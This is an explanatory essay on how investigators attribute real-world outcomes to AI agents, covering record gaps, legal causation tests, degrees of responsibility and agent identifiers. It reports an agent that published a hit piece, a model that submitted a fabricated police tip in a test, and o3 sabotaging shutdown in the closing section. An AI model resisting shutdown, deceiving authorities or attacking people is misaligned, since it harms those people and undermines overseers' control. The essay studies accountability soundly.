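# Attributing real-world outcomes to AI agents

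## The four questions behind attributing an outcome to an AI agent

Attributing an outcome to an AI agent means establishing whether an agent produced it, which agent it was, for whom it acted, and how much of the outcome it accounts for. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited supervision. The outcome may be a breached network, a fall in a share price, or a change in what people believe about a public figure. Agents already publish posts, write and run code, and negotiate with suppliers, but so do people and older software, so investigators can rarely tell from the outcome alone whether an agent had a part in it.

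*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, states that after an agent causes harm, investigators must find out which system did it and on whose authority. It describes the technical frameworks for this as being at an early stage.

### Agents, operators, providers and their records

An agent consists of a model and the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input. An agent instance is one running copy of this system, with its own task, context and permissions. An operator can start fifty instances from the same specification, and one may send a threatening message while the other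 forty-nine file invoices. Knowing which model or product was involved therefore narrows the search but doesn't identify the instance that sent the message.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on. The provider is the company that hosts the model the agent calls. One company can be both, for instance when it tests its own model. An overseer is anyone responsible for finding out what agents did, such as a regulator, a platform's abuse team, an auditor or a court.

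The provider, the operator and the victim or platform each hold different records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider keeps the input, output, time, session and account for every call to its model. The provider does not see the agent's tools or what the agent does with the output. The operator controls the goal, the instructions and the software around the model, so it could keep the most complete log of the agent's actions. But a careless operator may keep no log, and a dishonest one may alter it. The victim, or the platform where the harm occurs, sees the actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic.

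Chocron and colleagues call the result an "observability gap". Someone watching the agent from outside cannot see its model calls, and the provider cannot see the outside events that led to those calls. The gap mattered in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agents had carried it out.

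The size of the gap depends on who runs the agent. Chan points out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company running agents on its users' behalf tends to have access to all the agents' inputs and outputs. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, there is no provider, and a complete record exists only if the operator chose to make one.

### Four questions that are often run together

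Talk of "tracing" an outcome to an agent usually mixes four questions:

1. Was an AI agent involved at all?
2. Which instance was it, on which model and which account?
3. Who ran it?
4. Did its action produce the outcome, and how much of the outcome?

Researchers use "attribution" for different parts of this list. Chocron and colleagues use it to mean finding the operator responsible for an agent. Reid and colleagues divide it into identifying which agent caused an outcome (causal attribution) and identifying who authorised the agent's action (principal attribution). Two works on attribution may therefore have very little in common, and a method that performs well on one question may be useless for another.

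Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, shows how hard it can be to establish even whether an agent was involved. Every post there has a visible account, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past the site's agent verification and ran high-volume spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate autonomous posting from human intervention by timing. Agents on the site wake at set intervals, so their posts should be evenly spaced unless a person prompts them by hand. The study measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. The study treats scores below 0.5 as autonomous posting, scores above 1.0 as a sign of human intervention, and scores in between as undecided. A person using an ordinary scheduling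 script would also score low, so a low score is better evidence of automation than of an AI model at work.

An agent's involvement can also be partial. For example, an agent may write every word of a spam campaign that a person designed. *When Agents Talk* notes that Moltbook agents follow configuration files in which their operators set out beliefs, personality and posting rules.

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected code that the account submitted to matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Shambaugh investigated, and reported in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that an agent was running the account, but it doesn't show whose agent it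 was. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown.

The operator later came forward anonymously and told Shambaugh that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh then estimated on The Shamblog that there was a 75% chance the agent wrote the piece without direction, a 20% chance the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance a person was posing as an AI. These estimates put the likelihood of an agent's involvement at 95%, but they don't identify the operator and leave real doubt about how much of the attack was the operator's doing.

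In other cases, the model and its operator are beyond dispute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that, during an internal test at Anthropic, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted fabricated information about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Whether the tip changed anything in the investigation is a separate question that depends on what the police did with it.

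A Chinese case goes further, because the authorities imposed a penalty with the last question still open. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) describes a trader who used an AI tool to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, an industrial chemical. Four articles claimed a boiler failure and thirteen claimed earthquake damage; within a day or so of publication they had drawn 2,061 and 6,733 views. The trader made 85,000 yuan on soda ash futures over the same period. The securities regulator in Sichuan established the account, the person and the profit. When the trader objected that the articles had had no real effect on the market, the regulator answered that they had disrupted the normal flow of information in it. The report mentions no measurement of any effect on the price. (Strictly, this was a person with a writing tool rather than an agent, which is a further reason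 to ask about involvement separately.)

### From a false report to a called loan

Each of these cases involves one actor, one act and one place where the act took effect. Many outcomes that matter to overseers come at the end of a longer chain of events. Suppose that an agent publishes a false report that inspectors have shut a battery maker's main plant. Other accounts repeat it. Trading agents, which take in news and place orders, sell the company's shares, and the price falls by 12%. The company's founder has borrowed $6 million against shares that were worth $10 million that morning, and the loan terms let the bank demand repayment if the shares' value drops below 150% of the debt. The shares are now worth $8.8 million, or 147% of the debt, so the bank demands repayment.

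| Event | Who can see what | What stays out of their sight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes the report | The provider sees the model calls and the account behind them; the platform sees the post and the account that made it | The provider does not see where the text went; the platform does not see which model wrote it |
| Other accounts repeat it | The platform sees each repeat and its time | Whether people or agents run those accounts, and whether they first met the claim elsewhere |
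| Trading agents sell | Each trading firm sees the news its own agent took in and the orders it placed | Why other firms sold |
| The price falls | The exchange sees every order and trade in sequence | The reason behind any of them |
| The bank calls in the loan | The bank sees the share price, the loan terms and its own decision | Why the price fell |

The founder bears the loss and sees a letter from the bank. The provider may hold the best evidence about the report's author, but it has no reason to know that a loan exists.

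Something close to the first four steps happened on 7 April 2025, though published accounts identify no AI agent as the source. At about 8:30 am, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, gave a noncommittal answer on television about a 90-day pause in tariffs. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, reconstructed what followed. At 10:11 a small account on X posted that Trump was considering the pause, and two minutes later an account with 850,000 followers repeated it. The television channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters published a story that relied on CNBC. US stocks swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). Many investors trade through software that scans news for signals to buy or sell, according to an NBC News account that Axios linked to. Reporters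 could not find where the claim began, even with timestamped posts, broadcasts and prices.

### Why length hurts

The most obvious difficulty is that different organisations hold the records. Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join their logs. Better technology would help somewhat, but part of the obstacle is commercial. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that companies along an AI supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for confidentiality. It also notes that some risks arise only when the companies' products interact, so no single company knows of them beforehand.

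People and other systems also choose how to respond, which makes attribution harder. CNBC's staff could have waited for the White House, and the bank in the example could have given the founder a week. Ethicists of computing have long discussed this as the problem of "many hands". It is one of four barriers to accountability that *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) takes from earlier work by Nissenbaum and applies to machine learning. AI agents add a new kind of participant, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that make it hard to attribute cleanly.

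Influence can also run backwards along a seemingly simple causal chain. Czopek reports that the people behind the large X account told the Wall Street Journal they judged the tariff headline credible partly because the market was already moving. So the price rise was both a cause and an effect of the account repeating the headline.

Each added link also allows more rival causes. On 7 April the market began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the earliest post that Czopek found. Either the claim was already circulating somewhere less public (the small account later said that trading desks had been sending it round since 10:09), or something else started the rise. In the battery example, suppose the company had also published weak results that morning. The results alone would have lowered the share price by 5%, and the false report alone by 7%. Both together would have triggered the loan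 clause, but neither would have done so alone, since the shares would still have stood at 158% or 155% of the debt. Theories of causation differ on how to divide such a result between its causes, and even a complete log would not settle the question.

Reid and colleagues sort these failures into three kinds. In the first, the record has gaps. In the second, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. In the third, there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They attribute the first two to record-keeping, which seems optimistic for the second, since they describe that record as already complete.

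The problem of gaps, at least, lends itself to simple arithmetic. The five events in the table contain about ten links: from the operator to the instance, from the instance to the model call, from the call to the post, from the post to the repeats, from the repeats to the news feeds, from the feeds to the decisions to sell, from the decisions to the orders, from the orders to the price, from the price to the bank's valuation, and from the valuation to the demand for repayment. Suppose an overseer can recover each link with probability 0.9, and that success at one link has no bearing on success at another. The chance of recovering the whole chain is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

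0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A record that looks good at every point therefore yields a complete account about one time in three. The chance of a complete account falls below 50% at the seventh link. To recover the whole chain 90% of the time, the overseer would need a success rate of about 99% at each link.

The assumption of independence matters a good deal here, because one organisation keeps several of the records, and those tend to survive or vanish together. If two organisations held five links each, and each organisation had a 0.9 chance of having kept everything and otherwise kept nothing, the chance of a complete chain would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. That chance depends less on the number of events than on the number of separate record-keepers. The 35% is only the chance of recovering the evidence, not the probability that the agent caused the loan to fail or the agent's share of the blame.

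### Who needs an answer, and how sure they must be

Few overseers need all four questions answered to the same standard. A provider trying to stop ongoing harm needs to identify the right account quickly, but can learn the operator's legal name later. It can act on weak evidence if the step is reversible. Suppose a day's wrongful suspension costs an operator $1,000, while a day of continued harm costs the victims $9,000. Suspending the account then has the lower expected cost if there is more than a 10% chance that the account is the source of the harm.

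Engineers repairing a system need to know which instance went wrong and at which step. They often don't need to know who the operator is, and they can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the system again.

Liability requires much more, beginning with a person to hold liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap": for each act of an agent, the law must be able to establish whom the agent acted for, whether that person had the authority and capacity to act, and what rights and obligations follow, with evidence a court can rely on. How much proof of causation the law also requires depends on the rule. The Sichuan regulator could punish spreading false information without measuring its effect on the price, but the battery maker's founder, suing over the loan, would have to connect the report to the loss.

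Policymakers mostly need to know how often agents cause an outcome, rather than whether an agent caused it in a particular case. Chan suggests that aggregated data from agent identifiers could help measure how much agents do in different fields. Such a measure can be useful even if some individual cases are wrong, as long as the errors are not biased in one direction. Current data on failures are biased, however. Reid and colleagues note that the general incident databases record harms only once they are public, so they largely miss the failures that companies find and fix internally.

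## What makes an action a cause of an outcome

In the battery-maker example, the false report and the weak results together pushed the founder's shares below the level at which the bank could demand repayment. Without the report, the bank would have had no right to call in the loan. The report therefore passes the but-for test, which treats an action as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and criminal law.

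The weak results also pass the test, which is acceptable because most outcomes have several causes. But the test depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and even a perfect log records only what did happen. Whoever applies the test therefore needs a model of how the relevant part of the world works to work out the counterfactual.

### Where the but-for test breaks down

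Suppose a hospital's booking server crashes when it receives more than 10,000 requests a second. Agents A and B, run by different operators, each send it 15,000 a second at the same moment, and it crashes. The server would have crashed without A's traffic, and also without B's, so by the but-for test neither agent caused the crash. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Courts faced it long before computers, in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, an article on causation in tort law, calls it absurd to conclude that neither fire contributed.

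Now suppose that A's traffic crashes the server at 10:00 and B's arrives at 10:01, when there is nothing left to crash. This is preemption. A caused the crash and B did not, yet A fails the but-for test, because without A the server would have gone down a minute later. (One could reply that A caused the crash *at 10:00*. But then anything that hastened or delayed a crash by a millisecond would count as a cause of it.)

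In a third version, A acts alone, and a monitoring agent whose job is to block abnormal traffic does nothing. The monitor's failure passes the but-for test, since a block would have saved the server, but so does the inaction of every other person or program that could have blocked the traffic. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) raises the same problem with a hospital of 100 doctors, where one doctor forgets to treat a patient whom any of the other 99 could have treated.

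The test can also identify too few causes when it is applied to omissions. Suppose the monitor never sent a block command, and the firewall that should have carried it out was broken. Correcting either failure alone would not have changed the outcome, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, and Wright developed it into a general test. An action is a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that all actually held, that were together sufficient for the outcome, and that would not have been sufficient without the action. In the notation that Halpern uses, A is a cause of B if there is a set of events S = {A₁, …, Aₖ}, with A = A₁, such that:

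- every event in S occurred;
- S is sufficient for B;
- S − {A₁}, the same set without A, is not sufficient for B.

The action only has to be necessary to one set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) calls this weak necessity, because it holds regardless of what other sufficient sets exist.

When A and B flood the server together, one sufficient set consists of A's traffic, a running server and the absence of a block. This set doesn't need to include B's traffic. Without A's traffic, the remaining conditions in the set are not sufficient, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B.

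The test also works where no single action is necessary or sufficient. Wright discusses an old New York case in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. Each owner's discharge was trivial, but the combined sewage made a neighbour's land useless, and the court held that all 26 owners had caused the injury. Similarly, if thirty agents each send the server 1,000 requests a second, any eleven are enough to crash it, but ten are not. Each agent is therefore necessary to the sufficiency of some set of eleven, so all thirty are causes.

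Preemption is harder. Wright requires that every condition in the relevant causal law actually held, including that the server was still running when the traffic arrived. It was running when A's traffic arrived but not when B's did, so only A is a cause. Halpern objects with an example Wright also used, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright would add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. But Halpern points out that the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee her death, because either she lives long enough for the poison to kill her or she is dead already.

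Halpern takes "sufficient" to mean that the conditions guarantee the outcome, while Wright takes it to mean that a causal process ran to completion. Wright's reading gives the right answers, but an investigator must know which process ran to completion before applying the test. Halpern addresses this by writing the processes down as equations. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) does this for a definition modelled on NESS, and shows that under certain conditions this definition agrees with the one Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl.

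For omissions, Wright follows John Stuart Mill, who wrote that a sentry's absence does not produce a surprise attack but is the absence of something that would have prevented it. Such an absence can belong to a sufficient set, so the idle monitor is a cause. But the set is sufficient only if nobody else blocks the traffic either, so the inaction of everyone who could have blocked it is also a cause, just as under the but-for test. When two safeguards fail together, Wright considers which safeguard has to operate first. If a rental company supplies a car with bad brakes and the driver never tries to brake, the driver's failure is a cause and the company's is not, because the brakes were never used. By that reasoning, the silent monitor caused the crash and the broken firewall did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disagrees and argues that one omission cannot preempt another.

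### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The modified definition keeps the but-for question, but the investigator may first hold some facts fixed as they actually were.

It begins with a model M, which consists of variables and an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. A context u supplies the background facts. X = x is the candidate cause, which may be one action or several together, and φ is the outcome. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", ¬ means "not", and square brackets show which variables the investigator sets by hand. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

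- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The action and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** there is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different and W had stayed as it was, the outcome would not have happened.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

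In the preemption case, let A and B be 1 if agents A and B, respectively, send their traffic. Let HA and HB be 1 if that traffic hits a running server, and let C be 1 if the server crashes. The equations are HA = A, HB = B ∧ ¬HA (B's traffic hits only if A's has not), and C = HA ∨ HB (either hit is enough). Holding HB at its actual value of 0 and setting A to 0 makes C 0, so A is a cause. Setting B to 0 leaves C at 1 whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so B is not a cause.

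Without HB, the variable that records what happened to B's traffic, the model would represent preemption and a joint flood in the same way. Halpern points out that to prove one person's shot was fatal and another's was not, a lawyer looks for a fact that would differ between the two stories, such as which side the bullet entered. Here, that fact is the server's state when B's traffic arrived.

In the joint flood, the equation is C = A ∨ B. Changing A alone doesn't change C, even with B held at its actual value of 1. Changing both does, so A = 1 and B = 1 together are the cause, and each agent's action is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". The earlier versions of the definition count each action as a cause in its own right, because they let the investigator suppose that the other agent hadn't acted.

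For the idle monitor, the equation is C = A ∧ ¬M, where M is 1 if the monitor blocks the traffic. Setting M to 1 saves the server, so the monitor's failure is a cause. The investigator must then decide how to exclude everyone else who could have stepped in. One option is to leave them out of the model. Another is to rank possible situations by how normal they are and consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. This ranking excludes an unconnected engineer but not the assigned monitor, because only the monitor would normally block an attack. But Halpern concedes that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a convenient ranking. Assigned duties are a firmer basis for deciding whom to exclude. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed audit system for groups of AI agents, gives a missing intervention its own variable only where somebody had a duty to intervene.

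In the double failure, what counts as the cause depends on the choice of variables. Let P be 1 if the monitor sends a block command and F be 1 if the firewall works. The server crashes unless both are 1, so the two failures together form the cause. Suppose we add a variable R for "a command reaches a broken firewall" and write the crash as ¬P ∨ R. R was actually 0. If we hold R at 0 and set P to 1, the server survives, so the monitor's silence is a cause by itself and the firewall's failure is not part of it, as Wright would conclude. We could equally add a variable for "a working firewall receives no command", which would make the firewall's failure the cause instead. All three models predict a crash in the same circumstances. The definition gives no basis for choosing between them, but Wright's claim that the command comes first is an argument for the model with R.

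| Case | But-for | NESS (Wright) | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B flood the server together | Neither | Both | The two together; each is part of a cause |
| A crashes it before B's traffic arrives | Neither | A | A |
| A floods it and the monitor is idle | A, the monitor and anyone else who could have blocked it | A, the monitor and anyone else who could have blocked it | A and the monitor, if the model leaves others out or treats their help as abnormal |
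| The monitor is silent and the firewall is broken | Neither failure | The monitor's silence | Depends on the variables |

Whether an action counts as a cause depends on the causal model used. Halpern considers this a strength, because people who disagree can then argue about which model describes the world better. An overseer who names a cause without stating the model has therefore reported an incomplete finding.

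### Degree of responsibility

All these tests give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. If an action is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the action becomes decisive, meaning that the outcome would depend on it alone.

Suppose eleven trading agents own the same stock, and its price falls below a set level if at least six of them sell. If exactly six sell, any one of them could have prevented the fall by keeping its shares. No other change is needed, so k = 0 and each seller's degree of responsibility is 1. If all eleven sell, five others would have to keep their shares before any one seller's choice decided the outcome, so k = 5 and each seller's degree is 1/6. Chockler and Halpern get the same figures for voters in elections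 won 6–5 and 11–0.

| Number of sellers | Other changes needed (k) | Degree for each seller | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 11 | 5 | 1/6 | about 1.83 |

Each of these degrees measures how close one action came to being decisive, not its share of the outcome. Several actions can be fully decisive at once, so the degrees "need not sum to one", as Du and Chen write. Six sellers can each have a degree of 1, but they can't each owe the whole loss. Dividing each degree by the total would make them sum to one, but it would give 1/6 each for six sellers and 1/11 each for eleven, which is an equal split. Anyone dividing damages needs a separate rule.

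The measure also takes little account of size. Halpern describes one voter with a single vote and another with 1,000, both backing the winner. If the larger voter could have split its votes, the smaller one gets a degree of 1/2, because only one other variable has to change. Otherwise it gets 0. A tiny fund that sells alongside a huge one would be in the same position. Halpern calls the original "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives, such as weighting the variables or letting the degree shrink as 1/2ᵏ. The original definition works well enough for groups of similar agents, and software can compute it.

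Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for an actor who was unsure of the facts. It is the average of the action's degrees of responsibility across the situations the actor thought possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a firing squad of ten might have only one rifle with a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An overseer with an incomplete record can average degrees of responsibility in a similar way. Suppose it is equally likely that six agents sold and that eleven did. A known seller's degree of responsibility is 1 in the first case and 1/6 in the second, so its expected responsibility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/6, or about 0.58. These measures leave out intentions, so they do not amount to moral responsibility.

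### One event and many

Halpern distinguishes actual causality, which concerns a particular event, from type causality, which concerns kinds of events. "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causality, while "smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about type causality. Likewise, "this report led the bank to call in this loan" concerns actual causality, and "false reports lead banks to call in loans" concerns type causality.

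Claims about an average effect need many comparable cases, some with the action and some without, preferably assigned at random. Suppose 1,000 companies face false reports, and banks call in the founders' loans at 30 of them. At 1,000 similar companies without such reports, banks call in the founders' loans at 10. The average effect is 2 percentage points, or about 20 extra loans per 1,000 companies. That is good evidence for a policymaker deciding how seriously to take false reports.

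The figures are less informative about any one of the thirty founders. Since only about ten would have lost their loans anyway, at least twenty lost them because of a report. (The number could be as high as thirty if reports also saved ten other founders' loans, say by prompting their banks to be lenient.) So there is at least a two-thirds chance that a founder picked at random from the thirty lost the loan because of a report. Identifying which founders did requires evidence about each case: when the price fell, who sold and on what news, what else happened that day, and what the loan terms said. If all the participants were software, investigators could also rerun the events without the report, but they can't rerun the bank's part in them.

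A finding about one event also doesn't show how often such events happen. Reports can change many individual outcomes even when their average effect is zero, for example if they cause twenty founders to lose their loans and twenty others to keep theirs. Still, evidence about general patterns and evidence about single events each help us interpret the other. Knowing how traders usually react to plant closures makes it easier to judge what these traders would have done without the news.

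### Why a chain of causes may not reach its end

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, causation is not transitive, so A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. An overseer using this definition therefore can't establish that an action caused a distant outcome just by checking each link in the chain. The philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, built transitivity into his account of causation. A standard counterexample to transitivity, which Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, involves two doctors. Monday's doctor gives Billy his medicine, so Tuesday's doctor does not. One dose is harmless and two are lethal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold off, and that caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment did not cause Billy to be alive, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he would still have lived.

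Similarly, suppose the false report leads the battery maker to publish its excellent order figures, which keep its shares above the loan threshold. The report caused the company to publish the figures, and publishing them saved the loan from the report's effects. But it would be perverse to credit the report with saving the loan, which would have been safe without it.

Even after establishing every link in the chain, an overseer still needs to compare the final outcome with what would have happened without the first action. In the original example, the report passes this test because the shares would have stayed above the threshold without it.

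### Whether a later choice ends responsibility

There is an older objection to tracing outcomes down a long chain. The bank could have given the founder a week, so perhaps the loss is the bank's doing. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes how Hart and Honoré based the courts' causal principles on distinctions that people draw in ordinary life, and one such distinction is between causing harm and giving somebody else the chance to cause it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

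1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they brought it about. It isn't enough that the outcome would not have happened without them.
2. Nothing that came before makes a person act who chooses freely and knowingly. Earlier actions only provide an opportunity.
3. So if an outcome comes about through such a choice, the person who made the choice brought it about, and the earlier actor did not.
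4. An unforeseeable event is likewise a coincidence, and not something the earlier actor brought about.
5. Therefore, a free choice or an unforeseeable event between an action and an outcome ends the earlier actor's responsibility.

For an AI agent, the earlier actor would normally be its operator. The first premise is hard to deny. A president's assassin would not exist if the assassin's great-grandmother had never had a child, but nobody holds her responsible for the shooting. The second and third premises fit a common judgment about fires. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol. Her spill is a cause of the fire if Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in the petrol, but the law has traditionally held that it is not a cause if he throws the cigarette in maliciously.

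Yet the fire depends on Anne's spill in both versions, even though our willingness to hold her responsible for it changes. Wright distinguishes whether an action contributed to a harm, which is a matter of fact, from how far responsibility for the harm extends, which is a matter of principle or policy. This seems right, so even if the argument is sound, the false report remains a cause of the founder's loss.

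The idea that a later human act breaks the causal chain applies less widely than it first appears to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several conditions for such a break, including that the later actor must not be acting on a motive that the earlier actor supplied. Traders who sell because of a report that a plant has closed are acting on such a motive. So is the bank, less directly, since it demands repayment because the price has fallen.

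Another reply is that many reactions are foreseeable. People publish false market news precisely because others will trade on it, and a reaction the operator was counting on is hardly a coincidence. Common-law courts have a maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. For a later actor to break the causal chain, they also generally require that actor to have been seriously culpable, usually by intending the harm. Negligence is not enough, so a broadcaster who repeats a claim without checking it does not break the chain. But foreseeability has limits as a reply. If a speculator knows the report is false and spreads it further to profit from the fall, the original operator might well have foreseen that someone would do so, but the speculator seems much like the malicious Bob.

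An unforeseeable event after the report, such as a freak natural disaster, can break the chain of causation. But under common law, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a victim's unusual pre-existing weakness does not break it. By analogy, the operator could not escape responsibility by pointing out that few founders borrow so heavily against their shares.

Finally, the later actor may be an AI agent. The conditions in the encyclopedia entry are written for human beings and require a responsible agent, which excludes very young children, for example. If a trading agent is not responsible in this sense, its sale is more like the operation of a machine than a free choice, and the second premise doesn't apply. Its operator freely chose to deploy it, but usually before the report appeared, and the doctrine requires a later act. So a causal chain should be harder to break when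 it runs through AI agents than when it runs through people.

Blaming every agent whose action caused a harm would be open to abuse. Du and Chen describe an attacker who sets up an agent to issue a harmful command whenever it receives a message from a particular innocent agent, and to behave properly otherwise. The innocent agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Their system therefore finds a participant culpable only if it also breached a duty. The innocent agent breached none, so it is still counted as a cause but is not held at fault.

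## Agent identifiers and what they identify

The degree of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern define depends on how many separate actors there are. In the example of the thirty agents that flood a hospital's booking server, any eleven are enough to crash it. If thirty unrelated people run one agent each, nineteen other agents would have to stop before any one agent became decisive, so each person's degree of responsibility is 1/20. If three operators run ten agents each, only one other operator would have to stop, so each operator's degree is 1/2. If one operator runs all thirty, that operator's degree is 1. The server receives the same traffic in all three cases, so an overseer needs to know which agents share an operator to choose between these answers. The simplest way to know is for agents to carry identifiers.

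### What counts as one agent

An identifier can name a model, an instance, a session (one continuous exchange with a model), an account, a sub-agent, or a group of agents that share a goal. Four ordinary events show how well each of these remains a single, identifiable thing. Copying starts a second agent from the same files and instructions. Forking duplicates an agent in the middle of its work, including its memory, and the two then continue independently. A model update replaces the model that a running agent uses. In delegation, an agent starts sub-agents to do parts of its task.

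| The identifier names | Copying | Forking | Model update | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | All copies share it | Both branches share it | It changes, even mid-task | It misses sub-agents on other models |
| An instance | Each copy needs a new one | Two instances have one past | Unclear: the memory continues but the model doesn't | Each sub-agent needs its own |
| A session | Each copy opens a new one | Two sessions have the same beginning | The session may continue or end | Sub-agents open their own |
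| An account | Unchanged if the copies use it | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged unless sub-agents use another provider |
| A sub-agent | Copies have the same parent | Both branches have the same parent | As for any instance | It may start sub-agents of its own |
| A group with a shared goal | Copies belong if they share the goal | Branches leave if their goals diverge | The group survives if the goal does | It includes sub-agents that pursue the goal |

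Accounts are the most stable of these, but also the crudest, since one account may run fifty instances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attaches identifiers to instances, because instances of one model can behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. It compares an instance's identifier to the process ID that an operating system gives each running program. An instance's ID can still lead to information about the wider class. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) compares this to aircraft, where an ID identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also provides information about others.

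Instances can be hard to trace because they may last only minutes. Suppose the agent that published the false report about the battery maker had started three sub-agents. One of them, running on another company's model, invented the plant closure, returned its text and ended. An identifier for the publishing agent's model would point to the wrong model. An identifier for the publishing agent's account would lead to the operator, but not to the step that went wrong. To find that step, an investigator would need each instance to have an identifier that also recorded which agent had started it. Chan and colleagues propose using IDs to link the activities of sub-agents to the agent that created them.

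### Identifying the human and identifying the AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person or company the AI acts for. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as durable units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward and punish the agents themselves.

Arbel and colleagues think the second kind is needed partly because principals may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even without these problems, they think human liability would fall short, because people use agents to avoid making or checking every decision. They compare this to employment. If a Wal-Mart employee kills people, the law may hold Wal-Mart liable for careless hiring, but it would be perverse if the law could never hold the employee liable. AI agents already adjust their plans to costs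 and obstacles, so a penalty that obstructs an agent's goal should change what it does, whether or not it is conscious.

A penalty only works if it falls on the right target, and the right target depends on the agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If instead each twin is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves little, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. On this view, a thousand copies of a model could be one agent or a thousand, depending on whether they share goals.

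Some evidence suggests that models behave differently depending on whether they are told other copies of them exist. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that the computer held the only copy of them. This fits the idea that those models treat other copies as a continuation of themselves, but the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more serious, which could also explain the increase.

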